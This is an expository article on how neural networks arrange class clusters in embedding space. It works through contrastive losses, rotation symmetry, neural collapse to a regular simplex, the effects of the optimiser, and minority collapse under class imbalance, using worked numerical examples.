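# Geometry of class clustering in learned embedding spaces

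## Embeddings, clusters and what "position" means

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes for an input such as a photograph, a sentence or a second of speech. The network's later layers use this vector in place of the original input. A vector of, say, 512 numbers is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, so the distance between two inputs can be measured. Training tends to place inputs of the same class, such as photographs of cats, near one another, and these groups are called clusters. Their arrangement affects what a simple classifier can read from the network, whether the embeddings of two networks are comparable, and where an engineer would have to intervene to remove a concept.

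### Four points in the plane

Two dimensions are enough for the basic vocabulary. Suppose a network embeds two photographs of cats and two of lorries as

$$c_1=(1,\,0),\quad c_2=(0.8,\,0.6),\quad l_1=(-0.6,\,0.8),\quad l_2=(-1,\,0).$$

All four vectors have length 1, so they lie on the unit circle. In higher dimensions, the set of all vectors of length 1 is the unit hypersphere. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For $c_1$ and $c_2$, it is $1\times0.8+0\times0.6=0.8$. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle, and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, the cosine similarity equals the inner product. The table of all inner products is called the Gram matrix.

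| | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $l_1$ | $l_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −1 |
| $c_2$ | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| $l_1$ | −0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $l_2$ | −1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

The Gram matrix of cosine similarities determines every distance, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. It therefore fixes the shape of the arrangement up to rotation and reflection.

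The class mean is the average embedding of a class. It is $(0.9, 0.3)$ for the cats and $(-0.8, 0.4)$ for the lorries. Both means have length less than 1 (about 0.95 and 0.89) because the two members of each class point in slightly different directions. The mean of unit vectors has length 1 only when all the vectors are identical.

An added step scales a network's output vectors to length 1, partly because the network could otherwise raise the inner product of a pair simply by lengthening both vectors. Scaling also makes a large difference to results. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) compares three similarity measures under otherwise similar training and reports scores of 65.98 for cosine similarity with scaling, 10.63 for unscaled Euclidean distance and 0.43 for the unscaled inner product.

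An embedding's length still matters when embeddings are compared only by direction. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* that a loss based on cosine similarity moves each unscaled vector at right angles to itself, by an amount inversely proportional to its length. Each step makes the vector longer, which slows training. They also found that images unlike the training data get shorter vectors, and scaling all vectors to unit length discards that information.

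### Pull and push in two contrastive losses

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. A contrastive loss does this by pulling designated pairs of embeddings together and pushing other pairs apart. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, gave an early version that works on one pair at a time:

$$L=(1-Y)\,\tfrac12 D^2+Y\,\tfrac12\max(0,\;m-D)^2.$$

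Here $D$ is the distance between the two embeddings, $Y$ is 0 for a similar pair and 1 for a dissimilar one, and $m$ is a chosen distance called the margin. Hadsell and colleagues compare the loss terms to springs. A similar pair attracts with a force proportional to $D$, while a dissimilar pair repels with force $m-D$ within the margin and exerts no force beyond it. Without the repulsion, a network could bring the loss to zero by giving every input the same embedding.

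For $c_2$ in the example, with $m=1.5$, the other cat is 0.63 away and pulls with strength 0.63. The lorry $l_1$ is 1.41 away, just inside the margin, and pushes with strength 0.09. The lorry $l_2$, at 1.90, has no effect. Once every cat is at least $m$ from every lorry, this loss does not depend on how much farther apart they are.

Most recent work uses InfoNCE instead. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced it as a multiple-choice task: from a set of samples, pick out the one that truly belongs with the given context. They scored candidates with a learned product of two vectors. In the form now standard, which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) sets out, the score is the cosine similarity divided by a positive number $\tau$, the temperature:

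$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(s_+/\tau)}{\exp(s_+/\tau)+\sum_k\exp(s_k/\tau)}.$$

Here $s_+$ is the similarity to the matching item, and the $s_k$ are the similarities to the other items, called negatives. The fraction is a softmax, which turns these similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, $p_+$ for the match and $p_k$ for each negative. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, differentiate the loss and find a pull of $(1-p_+)/\tau$ on the matching similarity and a push of $p_k/\tau$ on each negative one. The pushes add up to the pull. A gradient step therefore moves the embedding towards its match and away from a weighted average of its negatives. The most similar negatives get the most weight, as *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) stresses.

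For $c_2$ at temperature 1, with $c_1$ as its match, the probabilities are 0.61 for $c_1$, 0.27 for $l_1$ and 0.12 for $l_2$. So $l_1$ supplies 69% of the push and $l_2$ supplies 31%. The combined force moves $c_2$ clockwise around the circle, towards $c_1$. At temperature 0.1, $l_1$, the nearer lorry, supplies more than 99.9% of the push, but the total force is tiny because the probability of $c_1$ is already almost 1.

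Temperature thus sets how local the repulsion is. Wang and Liu show that all negatives repel equally as $\tau$ grows without limit, while only the nearest one counts as $\tau$ approaches zero. In their experiments, a network trained on the loss at the zero limit learned nothing useful. Between these extremes, on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, a temperature of 0.07 spread the embeddings evenly and 0.2 produced visible local clusters. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) introduced SupCon, a variant in which all examples with the same label count as matches. The paper reports that a temperature of 0.1 worked best for its main image network and that choosing a good temperature improved performance by nearly 3%.

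Unlike the margin loss, InfoNCE has no radius beyond which repulsion stops. It pulls matching pairs together and keeps pushing all other pairs apart. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020) calls these two tendencies alignment and uniformity.

### Three senses of position

The question "Where is the cat cluster?" can mean at least three things, and a network's training may determine the answer in one sense but not in another.

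"Position" can mean the relative distances between classes, such as how far the cat mean is from the lorry mean compared with other pairs. The Gram matrix of the class means determines all of these distances. One well-known arrangement is the regular simplex, in which all class means are equally far apart.

It can also be a question about neighbours. Put four classes at the corners of a square, in the order cats, dogs, lorries, ships. Now exchange dogs and lorries. The square is the same, with the same set of distances, but cats and dogs were adjacent and are now opposite. Wang and Liu draw this situation with four images on a sphere and point out that the exchange leaves the contrastive loss unchanged, although one of the two arrangements is far more useful. The loss treats every non-matching pair alike, so if related classes do end up adjacent, the cause must lie in the data or in the network.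 (In a regular simplex the question is empty, since everything is equally near to everything else.)

A designer can choose which inputs are neighbours in the embedding space by setting weights in the loss. Vock, Duchesnay and Dufumier (2026), in *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning*, analyse a weighted InfoNCE loss in which each pair of inputs has its own degree of similarity $w_{ij}$. If all the weights are positive and the embedding space can accommodate the result, then at the minimum the scaled similarity of each pair equals $\log w_{ij}$ plus a constant.

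The remaining sense is absolute direction: which coordinates the cat cluster has, and whether it will have them again if someone trains the network afresh. Here a rotation is instructive. Turn the four example points by about 37 degrees, with the matrix

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cats move to $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.28, 0.96)$, the lorries to $(-0.96, 0.28)$ and $(-0.8, -0.6)$. Every coordinate has changed. Yet the inner product of the two cats is $0.8\times0.28+0.6\times0.96=0.8$, as before, and the other entries of the Gram matrix are the same too. This holds for any rotation in any number of dimensions, because $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix:

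$$(Rx)^\top(Ry)=x^\top R^\top R\,y=x^\top y.$$

Rotating all the embeddings together preserves their inner products, so a loss computed only from inner products does not change. If one arrangement minimises the loss, so do all its rotated copies. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states this as a theorem that covers InfoNCE and most of its relatives, and *CCAR* (2026) notes that SupCon inherits the symmetry even though it uses labels. The labels specify which points belong together, but not the direction in which each group should lie. An ordinary classifier has the same symmetry, because its loss depends on inner products between the embeddings and the classifier's weights, and both can be rotated together.

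In the cases where Vock and colleagues prove uniqueness, embeddings that minimize the loss can differ only by rotation and reflection. The minimum therefore fully determines the embedding's shape but not its direction.

### Axes that training favours anyway

The rotation argument concerns the loss. Training also involves an architecture and an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and either can single out some axes.

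The clearest case is a network that cannot output negative numbers. Rotating two classes at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ by 37 degrees would give one of them a negative coordinate, so the network cannot produce the rotated version. Wang and colleagues add this constraint to contrastive learning by setting negative outputs to zero. About 90% of the coordinates in each image's embedding are then zero, and the images that activate a given coordinate mostly come from the same class.

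Milder influences, such as the activation function (the non-linear step between layers), can also affect where embeddings gather. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, with activation functions that act along axes he chose instead of the usual coordinate axes. After training, the embeddings gathered around the chosen axes and showed no preference for the usual ones. Bird kept the other ingredients neutral, so the activation function is a convincing cause, though only in small networks on simple image data.

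In large language models, the optimiser is the suspected cause of privileged coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined the residual stream of a 200-million-parameter transformer, the running vector of 1,280 numbers to which each layer adds its output. In principle, no coordinate of that vector is special, but in a typical layer 20 to 60 coordinates reached extreme values. These extremes remained when Elhage and colleagues changed the normalisation step, but disappeared from the stream when they put fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers during training. The model performed equally well with the rotations. They provisionally attributed the extremes to Adam, the most widely used optimiser, because they had ruled out the alternatives.

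Adam is a plausible cause because it adjusts the step size of each coordinate separately. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves that plain gradient descent, which does not do this, produces the same model if the parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) compared the two optimizers in a transformer's attention layers, where only the product of two weight matrices affects the output. Singh trained copies of a model that started with rotated matrices but computed the same function. The copies stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products differed by 56%.

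None of this predicts where the cat class will be in the embedding space. Singh notes that Adam still behaves identically when coordinates are swapped or change sign. So a preference for axes reduces the possible directions from infinitely many to a finite list, but which class gets which axis still depends on the random initialization, the data and the architecture.

### Reading and altering a concept

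Researchers usually read an embedding with a linear probe, a linear classifier or regressor fitted to the embeddings of a trained network without changing the network. Van den Oord and colleagues used one to test whether their speech network, trained without labels, had learned to distinguish 41 speech sounds. The probe was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 27.6% for an untrained network of the same design. When they added a hidden layer to the probe, accuracy rose to 72.5%. A linear probe can fail even when the embedding contains the information, because it can only separate classes with flat boundaries.

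A still simpler reading is the difference of class means. For cats against lorries it is $(0.9,0.3)-(-0.8,0.4)=(1.7,-0.1)$, which points almost exactly along the first axis. Scaling this vector to length 1 gives the concept's direction $d$. The inner product $z^\top d$ then measures how cat-like an embedding $z$ is: 1.00 and 0.76 for the two cats, −0.65 and −1.00 for the lorries.

Suppression removes that component while the network runs, replacing $z$ with $z-(z^\top d)\,d$. In the example, all four points then fall on one line, with the cats at 0.06 and 0.65 and the lorries at 0.76 and −0.06. The two class means coincide, and a threshold on the line can no longer separate the classes.

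Weight ablation permanently removes chosen dimensions from the computation by setting to zero the weights that write to and read from them. Its effect therefore depends on absolute direction. Deleting the first coordinate of the original example leaves 0 and 0.6 for the cats and 0.8 and 0 for the lorries, which no threshold can separate. Deleting it after the 37-degree turn leaves 0.6 and 0.96 for the cats and 0.28 and −0.6 for the lorries, which a threshold of 0.4 separates perfectly. Suppression works equally well in both cases, provided one recomputes $d$ after the turn. Ablating a coordinate works only if the concept lies along that coordinate, which the loss does not guarantee.

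### Distances on a flat plot

Papers often plot clusters with UMAP, an algorithm that places high-dimensional points on a plane. UMAP finds each point's nearest neighbours, rescales the distances around each point by local density, and then moves the points on the plane, pulling neighbours together and pushing randomly drawn other pairs apart. Two well-separated clusters share few or no neighbour links, so the gap between them in the plot depends heavily on the repulsion, the starting layout and the settings, and only loosely on the original distance. The rescaling also makes tight and loose clusters look about the same size.

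Better settings would not fix this, because a plane can hold at most three points at equal distances from one another. A flat picture of ten equidistant classes must therefore show some pairs as closer than others. If cats appear beside dogs in such a plot, their closeness may be an artefact. A reader can check by computing the distances between class means in the full space.

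## Image classes of equal size: the regular simplex

Standard image classifiers trained long enough on classes of equal size place their class means at nearly equal distances from one another, close to the corners of a regular simplex. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) documented this arrangement in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* and named it neural collapse. The shape depends only on the number of classes, so it can be predicted before training, but that number doesn't determine which class ends up at which corner.

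### Training past zero error

A classifier's training error usually reaches zero long before its loss does. The standard classification loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. An image counts as correctly classified once the right class has the highest probability, but the loss keeps falling as that probability rises further, for example from 0.6 to 0.99. Papyan and colleagues call the period after zero error the terminal phase of training. They counted it as starting at 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% for ImageNet), because several datasets contain mislabelled images that a network may never fit.

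They trained three families of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, from MNIST's handwritten digits to ImageNet's photographs. If a dataset's classes were unequal in size, they sampled it down to make them equal, for instance to 5,000 images per digit. They tried 10 or 25 learning rates for each of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, training 480 networks in total, and kept the learning rate with the lowest final test error. They trained each network for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the data) using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, and this choice of optimiser turned out to matter.

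At intervals they recorded the embedding of every training image just before the network's final linear classifier. Write $\mu_c$ for the mean of class $c$, $\mu_G$ for the average of all embeddings, $m_c=\mu_c-\mu_G$ for the centred class mean and $w_c$ for the classifier's weight vector for that class. With $K$ classes, four things happened as training went on:

- Embeddings converged on their class means, which is within-class collapse. The measure is $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger})/K$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of embeddings around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around $\mu_G$, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. It fell towards zero.
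- The centred means $m_c$ approached equal lengths, and the cosine between any two of them approached $-1/(K-1)$. These are the properties of a regular simplex.
- Each weight vector $w_c$ became proportional to $m_c$.
- On test images, the classifier's choice agreed more and more often with a simple rule: pick the class whose mean is nearest.

Papyan and colleagues plot these quantities as curves. *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers for a small ResNet trained with the 2020 settings on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Under SGD, the clusters became very tight but formed only an approximate simplex. The within-class measure fell by 99.3% from its value at initialisation, the departure from the simplex by 63%, and the mismatch between weights and class means by 75%.

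Papyan and colleagues prove that once the classes have collapsed to a simplex, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to the centred means and always picks the nearest mean, so the classifier's alignment and the nearest-mean rule need no separate explanation. They also offer a reason why a simplex would be a good choice. Suppose each embedding is its class mean plus a little random noise, and no mean may be longer than 1. When the noise is very small, nearly all mistakes go to the nearest wrong mean, so the error rate depends on the smallest distance between any two means, which the regular simplex makes as large as possible. This argument shows that the simplex is the best arrangement under these assumptions, but it does not explain why gradient descent should produce it.

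The practical benefits were modest. Test accuracy rose between the first epoch with zero training error and the final epoch in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. It fell for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for both ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet, by 2.7 points in the worst case. The networks also became harder to fool with small changes to an image. The learning rate was cut on a schedule during the same training runs, so these results do not show that collapse caused the improvements.

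### The angle between two corners

The value $-1/(K-1)$ follows from two facts about a regular simplex: its corners average to zero, and all pairs of corners form the same angle. Take $K$ vectors $u_1,\dots,u_K$ of length 1 with sum zero, and let $c$ be the cosine that every pair shares. The squared length of the sum contains $K$ products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and $K(K-1)$ products of two different vectors, each equal to $c$:

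$$0=\Big\|\sum_i u_i\Big\|^2=K+K(K-1)\,c\quad\Longrightarrow\quad c=-\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

The squared length of the sum of $K$ unit vectors cannot be negative, so if every pair has the same cosine, that cosine is at least $-1/(K-1)$. The regular simplex reaches this bound, so it places the classes as far apart as possible while keeping them equally far apart.

| Classes | Cosine | Angle | Distance between corners |
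|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.500 | 120° | 1.73 |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° | 1.49 |
| 100 | −0.010 | 90.6° | 1.42 |

Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and the directions from its center to any two corners are 120 degrees apart. With a hundred classes, the angle is about 90.6 degrees, so the directions are hard to distinguish from a perpendicular set.

The average cosine is weak evidence for a simplex. When classes are equal in size, subtracting $\mu_G$ makes their means sum to zero. If the means also have equal lengths, their cosines must average $-1/(K-1)$ in any arrangement, by the calculation above. Only a simplex has this cosine for every pair, so the spread of the cosines across pairs is a better test. Papyan and colleagues found that this spread shrank towards zero.

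### Two theorems about freely movable points

In *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) worked out which arrangement of embeddings minimizes the loss, for both cross-entropy and SupCon.

Their main assumption is that the network can place the embedding of each training image wherever it likes. The network itself then drops out of the problem, leaving a set of labelled points that move freely. This simplification is the unconstrained features model. Graf and colleagues also assume that every class has the same number of examples, and that the number of classes satisfies $K\le h+1$, where $h$ is the dimension of the embedding space. A regular simplex with $K$ corners needs $K-1$ dimensions, so it does not exist if there are more classes than that. (The 512-dimensional embeddings of a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, have room for 513.)

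For cross-entropy, let no embedding be longer than $\rho$ and no weight vector longer than $r$. Graf and colleagues prove that

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}\;\ge\;\log\!\left(1+(K-1)\exp\!\left(-\frac{K\rho r}{K-1}\right)\right).$$

The loss reaches this bound only if the examples of each class all map to a single point, these class points form a regular simplex of radius $\rho$, and each weight vector has length $r$ and points toward its class's corner.

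With ten classes and $\rho r=5$, an image at the optimum scores $5$ for its own class and $5\times(-1/9)=-0.56$ for each of the other nine. The loss is $\log(1+9e^{-5.56})\approx0.034$, which means a probability of about 97% for the correct class. If the ten classes lay at right angles instead, with matching weights, the wrong classes would score 0 and the loss would be 0.059. Limits on length are essential because longer vectors would lower the loss in either arrangement. In another version of the theorem, Graf and colleagues replace the limit on the weights with the usual penalty on their size, and the simplex is still the optimum.

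SupCon involves no classifier. It compares embeddings within a batch $B$, the random selection of examples in a single training step. Let $P_i$ be the other examples in the batch with the same label as example $i$. With embeddings $z_i$ of length 1 and temperature $\tau$, the loss is

$$L_B=-\sum_{i\in B}\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\log\frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in B,\;k\neq i}\exp(z_i^\top z_k/\tau)},$$

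where an example without a match in the batch contributes nothing. This is InfoNCE averaged over all matching examples, except that the other matches also appear in the denominator. Graf and colleagues add up $L_B$ over every possible batch of a given size, which must be at least 3, and prove that the total is smallest exactly when each class has collapsed to a point and the points form a regular simplex.

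The proof has to work with the sum of the $L_B$ rather than batch by batch, because no single arrangement minimises every $L_B$ at once. For example, a batch of seven cats, one dog and one lorry has a different best arrangement from a batch with three of each.

It begins by replacing individual similarities with averages. Consider a class with $l$ members in a batch of $b$. By Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a convex function to its value at the average, this class contributes at least

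$$l\,\log\!\big(l-1+(b-l)\,e^{S/\tau}\big),$$

where $S$ is the average similarity between the class and the rest of the batch, minus the average similarity within the class. A second use of Jensen's inequality averages $S$ over classes and batches. To make the bound small, similarity within classes should be high and similarity between classes low.

For the attraction part, two vectors of length 1 have an inner product of at most 1, with equality only if they are identical. Similarity within a class is therefore highest when the class collapses to a point.

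Repulsion takes more work because three or more classes cannot all lie opposite one another. Graf and colleagues use the squared length of the sum of all $N$ training embeddings. It cannot be negative, and it equals the sum of all inner products, so the products between classes cannot total less than minus the products within classes:

$$\sum_{\text{different classes}} z_n^\top z_m\;\ge\;-\sum_{\text{same class}} z_n^\top z_m\;\ge\;-\frac{N^2}{K}.$$

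Both inequalities become equalities when the embeddings sum to zero and every class has collapsed, so collapse allows the strongest attraction and the strongest repulsion at the same time. There are $N^2(K-1)/K$ ordered pairs from different classes, so their average inner product is $-1/(K-1)$, the cosine between two vertices of the regular simplex. Equal class sizes matter here because only then does every pair from different classes have the same total weight across all batches.

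Jensen's inequality becomes an equality only if all similarities between classes are the same, so in that case no pair deviates from the average. Points that sum to zero and have equal pairwise similarities form a regular simplex.

Graf and colleagues checked the result on a problem small enough to enumerate all possible batches. They used twelve points on a circle, divided into three classes, which gave 167,960 possible batches of nine. Gradient descent on the points reached an average loss of 12.12016 per batch, compared with a theoretical minimum of 12.12015.

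### Interchangeable corners

The theorems determine every distance between classes at the optimum, but not the simplex's orientation, because both losses are symmetric under rotation. They also do not determine which class goes to which corner. Ten classes can be assigned to ten corners in 3,628,800 ways, all with the same loss.

Reassigning classes to different corners of a regular simplex does not change which classes are neighbours, as it can in a square, because exchanging two corners only reflects the whole figure. In CIFAR-10, for example, the cat mean at the optimum is as far from the dog mean as from the truck mean.

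The regular simplex follows from treating embeddings as free points. The calculation uses only the images' labels, so it makes no difference that cats look more like dogs than like trucks. The theorems would still hold if the labels were assigned at random, provided the classes stayed equal in size. A perfect simplex on the training images is therefore compatible with pure memorisation, and is no evidence that the network will do well on new images.

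### A ResNet-18 on CIFAR

A real network cannot place its embeddings freely, so Graf and colleagues also tested how close training comes to the optimum. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, for 100,000 steps with batches of 256. One group of networks used ordinary cross-entropy. For a second group, they trained with SupCon at temperature 0.1, then froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to its embeddings. A third group used cross-entropy with the classifier's weights fixed at the corners of a simplex before training.

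SupCon produced class means much closer to a simplex than cross-entropy did, with tighter clusters around them. Under cross-entropy, the classifier's weights formed a simplex on average, but the embeddings deviated slightly from it. The deviations varied more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Graf and colleagues left out the small network that usually sits between the embedding and the loss, so their results are limited evidence about SupCon as people normally use it.

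On CIFAR-10, the measured angles differed noticeably from the theory, which Graf and colleagues attribute to the architecture. A standard ResNet sets negative values to zero before its final classifier, so no two class means can be more than 90 degrees apart. A regular simplex of ten classes needs 96.4 degrees between means. With a hundred classes, the required angle is only 90.6 degrees, so the restriction has little effect.

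The ResNets in the 2020 experiments also had non-negative outputs, yet their class means approached a simplex. The two results are compatible because Papyan and colleagues measured angles from the average of all embeddings, whereas Graf and colleagues measured them from the origin. Subtracting the average from ten mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length gives an exact regular simplex. A network with non-negative outputs can therefore produce a regular simplex, but not one centred on the origin.

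Cross-entropy reached a loss of 0.000248 on CIFAR-10, against a theoretical minimum of 0.0000764. SupCon reached 824.731, against a minimum of 824.487. Most of the SupCon loss is unavoidable. An image with 25 classmates in its batch cannot give each of them more than 1/25 of the probability, so its loss is at least $\log 25\approx3.2$, or about 824 for a batch of 256. The two losses are therefore better compared by their gaps above the minimum. With five times as many training steps, cross-entropy fell to 0.000227, closing about 12% of its gap, while SupCon fell to 824.523, closing about 85%. Graf and colleagues estimated the SupCon losses from 1,000 batches, so the 85% is rough, but it is consistent with the angles.

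When training included random crops and flips, the SupCon networks also made fewer mistakes on new images. Their error rate was 5.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.2% and 6.3% for the two cross-entropy variants, and 24.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.3% and 27.0%. Without crops and flips, the three methods' error rates on CIFAR-100 were within half a percentage point of one another. Networks closer to a simplex had better results in these comparisons, but the methods differ in other ways too.

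One of those differences appeared when Graf and colleagues replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones and counted the steps needed to fit the training set perfectly. For cross-entropy, the number of steps rose roughly in proportion to the share of random labels. For SupCon it rose much faster, and on CIFAR-10 the networks could no longer fit the data once more than 80% of the labels were random. Graf and colleagues attribute this to SupCon pulling together every pair of images with the same label. A CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images contains about 12.5 million such pairs, so a wrongly labelled image conflicts with thousands of others, while cross-entropy imposes only one requirement per image. The two losses have the same ideal arrangement, but it can be much harder to reach with SupCon.

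### Later theory and the choice of optimiser

Theorists have since examined how far the result depends on treating embeddings as free points. Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, reviews several of their findings. Zhu and colleagues showed that, for free points and cross-entropy with a penalty on size, every global minimum is a simplex and every other critical point is a saddle from which the loss can decrease. Súkeník and colleagues found that in models with several free layers, arrangements that use fewer dimensions can have a lower loss than collapsed ones. They later proved that certain ResNets and transformers have approximately collapsed optima, and that the approximation improves with depth. Hong and Ling included the data in their analysis of shallow networks and found that collapse depends on how clearly the data separate the classes. Collapse can also occur in networks that perform poorly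 on new examples.

All of these results describe the best possible arrangement, which an optimiser may not move towards. Zhao and colleagues tested this in more than 3,900 training runs with small VGG and ResNet networks on three image datasets. They varied the optimiser, learning rate, momentum and weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In nearly all practical settings, the measures of collapse became small only with weight decay.

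How weight decay is applied also mattered. SGD and Adam include it in the gradient. Their variants, SGDW and AdamW, shrink the weights in a separate step. For each measure, the table gives first the value from the 2020 settings on Fashion-MNIST, then the value from the run in which that optimiser best aligned the classifier with the class means. Lower values mean stronger collapse.

| Optimiser | Weight decay | Within-class spread | Departure from simplex | Classifier misalignment |
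|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | in the gradient | 0.05; 0.02 | 0.29; 0.19 | 0.35; 0.13 |
| SGDW | separate | 0.26; 0.01 | 0.46; 0.15 | 0.80; 0.10 |
| Adam | in the gradient | 0.04; 0.04 | 0.29; 0.23 | 0.29; 0.17 |
| AdamW | separate | 0.20; 0.01 | 0.54; 0.14 | 0.78; 0.49 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that neural collapse does not emerge under AdamW. They base their explanation on the sum of the classifier's weight vectors, which must be zero if the vectors form a simplex. For an image with embedding $h$, the gradient of the loss for class $c$'s weight vector is $(p_c-y_c)\,h$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The $p_c$ and the $y_c$ each sum to 1 over all classes, so the gradients sum to zero. Under SGD, the loss therefore never changes the sum of the weight vectors, and weight decay shrinks that sum exponentially towards zero.

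Adam and AdamW rescale the gradient separately for each coordinate, so the updates no longer cancel. Zhao and colleagues analyse the extreme case where the optimiser uses only the sign of each gradient and the embeddings already form a simplex. With ten classes, each coordinate then gets one step in one direction and nine in the other, a net of eight steps. If weight decay is a separate step of strength $\lambda$, the sum settles at $(K-2)/\lambda$ in each coordinate instead of zero. If the decay is part of the gradient, it can flip some of the signs as the weights grow, and the sum can return to zero.

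The table suggests that AdamW can place the classes at the corners of a simplex, although it did so poorly with the 2020 settings. In its best-aligned run, AdamW's class means were at least as close to a simplex as any other optimiser's, and its clusters were equally tight. Only the classifier remained badly misaligned. Zhao and colleagues call this combination partial collapse.

In one experiment on MNIST, Zhao and colleagues kept the total weight decay constant but moved it step by step from the separate update into the gradient, gradually turning AdamW into Adam. The measures of collapse improved smoothly, while accuracy on held-out images hardly changed.

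### Networks that stop short

No finite training run reaches the optimum, and researchers have not agreed on a value at which a network counts as collapsed. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the departure from the simplex never fell much below 0.1. Two of their runs with different momentum ended with almost the same training loss but clearly different measures of collapse, so a low loss does not guarantee a particular shape.

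Even the tightening of clusters can stall. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained networks with cross-entropy and Adam for 600 epochs. The networks classified every training image correctly from the tenth epoch on, yet the variance within classes never fell below 7.6% of the variance between them. To get below 1%, Rupa switched to a squared-error loss after 200 epochs. Each pairing of network and dataset then had a characteristic average embedding length at collapse, for example about 1.05 for a five-layer network on MNIST. When Rupa rescaled the embeddings to 0.3 or 3 times their length, further training returned them to the same average length. The overall size of the simplex, which Graf and colleagues fix by assumption, may therefore be reproducible as well, at least in small networks.

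Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, confirmed neural collapse on training images but found that CIFAR-10 test images did not collapse in the same way in a ResNet-18. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues, citing earlier measurements, that neither embeddings in deep networks nor recordings from the brain area that recognises objects support the hypothesis of neural collapse. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of networks and images. Papyan and colleagues measured training images in networks trained well past the point of zero error, where collapse should be strongest.

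The simplex is a good first approximation to the position of the cat cluster in a balanced classifier after long training, but a poor one in a network that stopped training early. In an imperfect simplex, some class means are closer together than others, and only these differences in distance could reflect a resemblance between cats and dogs.

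## Unequal classes, and more classes than the space has room for

The regular simplex is the best arrangement for up to d + 1 classes of equal size in a d-dimensional embedding space. If some classes are much rarer than others, the rare ones move closer together and can merge. With more than d + 1 classes, some pairs must lie closer together than others, even when every class has the same number of images.

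### Why rare classes move together

Suppose 70% of the training images show birds, 15% cars and 15% planes. If two images are picked at random, the probability of a bird followed by a car is $0.7\times0.15=0.105$, and the probability of a car followed by a plane is $0.15\times0.15=0.0225$. A contrastive loss therefore pushes cars away from birds almost five times as often as it pushes them away from planes. The loss falls most when cars and planes both move away from birds, and on a circle or sphere this brings cars and planes closer together.

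A classifier has a similar imbalance. Every image of another class pushes a rare class's weight vector away from that image's embedding. Most of those images belong to the common class, so the weight vectors of two rare classes get nearly the same push. In 2021, Fang, He, Long and Su described the extreme outcome, in which the embeddings of several rare classes converge on a single point, and called it minority collapse.

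### Computing the class means from the class sizes

Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, in *Neural and Minority Collapse in Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, proved that minority collapse also occurs under contrastive losses, and showed how to compute the best class means for any class sizes. They treat embeddings as free points. For InfoNCE at temperature 1 with a very large number of negatives, the loss satisfies

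$$L\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i\log\Big(1+\sum_j r(j\mid i)\,e^{\mu_i^\top\mu_j-1}\Big),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share of images in class $i$, $\mu_i$ is the class mean, and $r(j\mid i)$ is the probability that a negative for an image of class $i$ comes from class $j$. The loss reaches this bound only if every class has collapsed to a point on the unit hypersphere. Unequal sizes therefore do not prevent within-class collapse. They only change where the points lie.

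A direct search for the best points on a sphere can stop at an arrangement that is only locally best, so Nguyen and colleagues search over Gram matrices instead. The bound is a strictly convex function of the inner products between class means, which are the entries of the Gram matrix. The possible Gram matrices form a convex set, so exactly one is best, and standard software can find it. Factorising it gives the class means, up to rotation and reflection, and they never need more than $K-1$ dimensions for $K$ classes.

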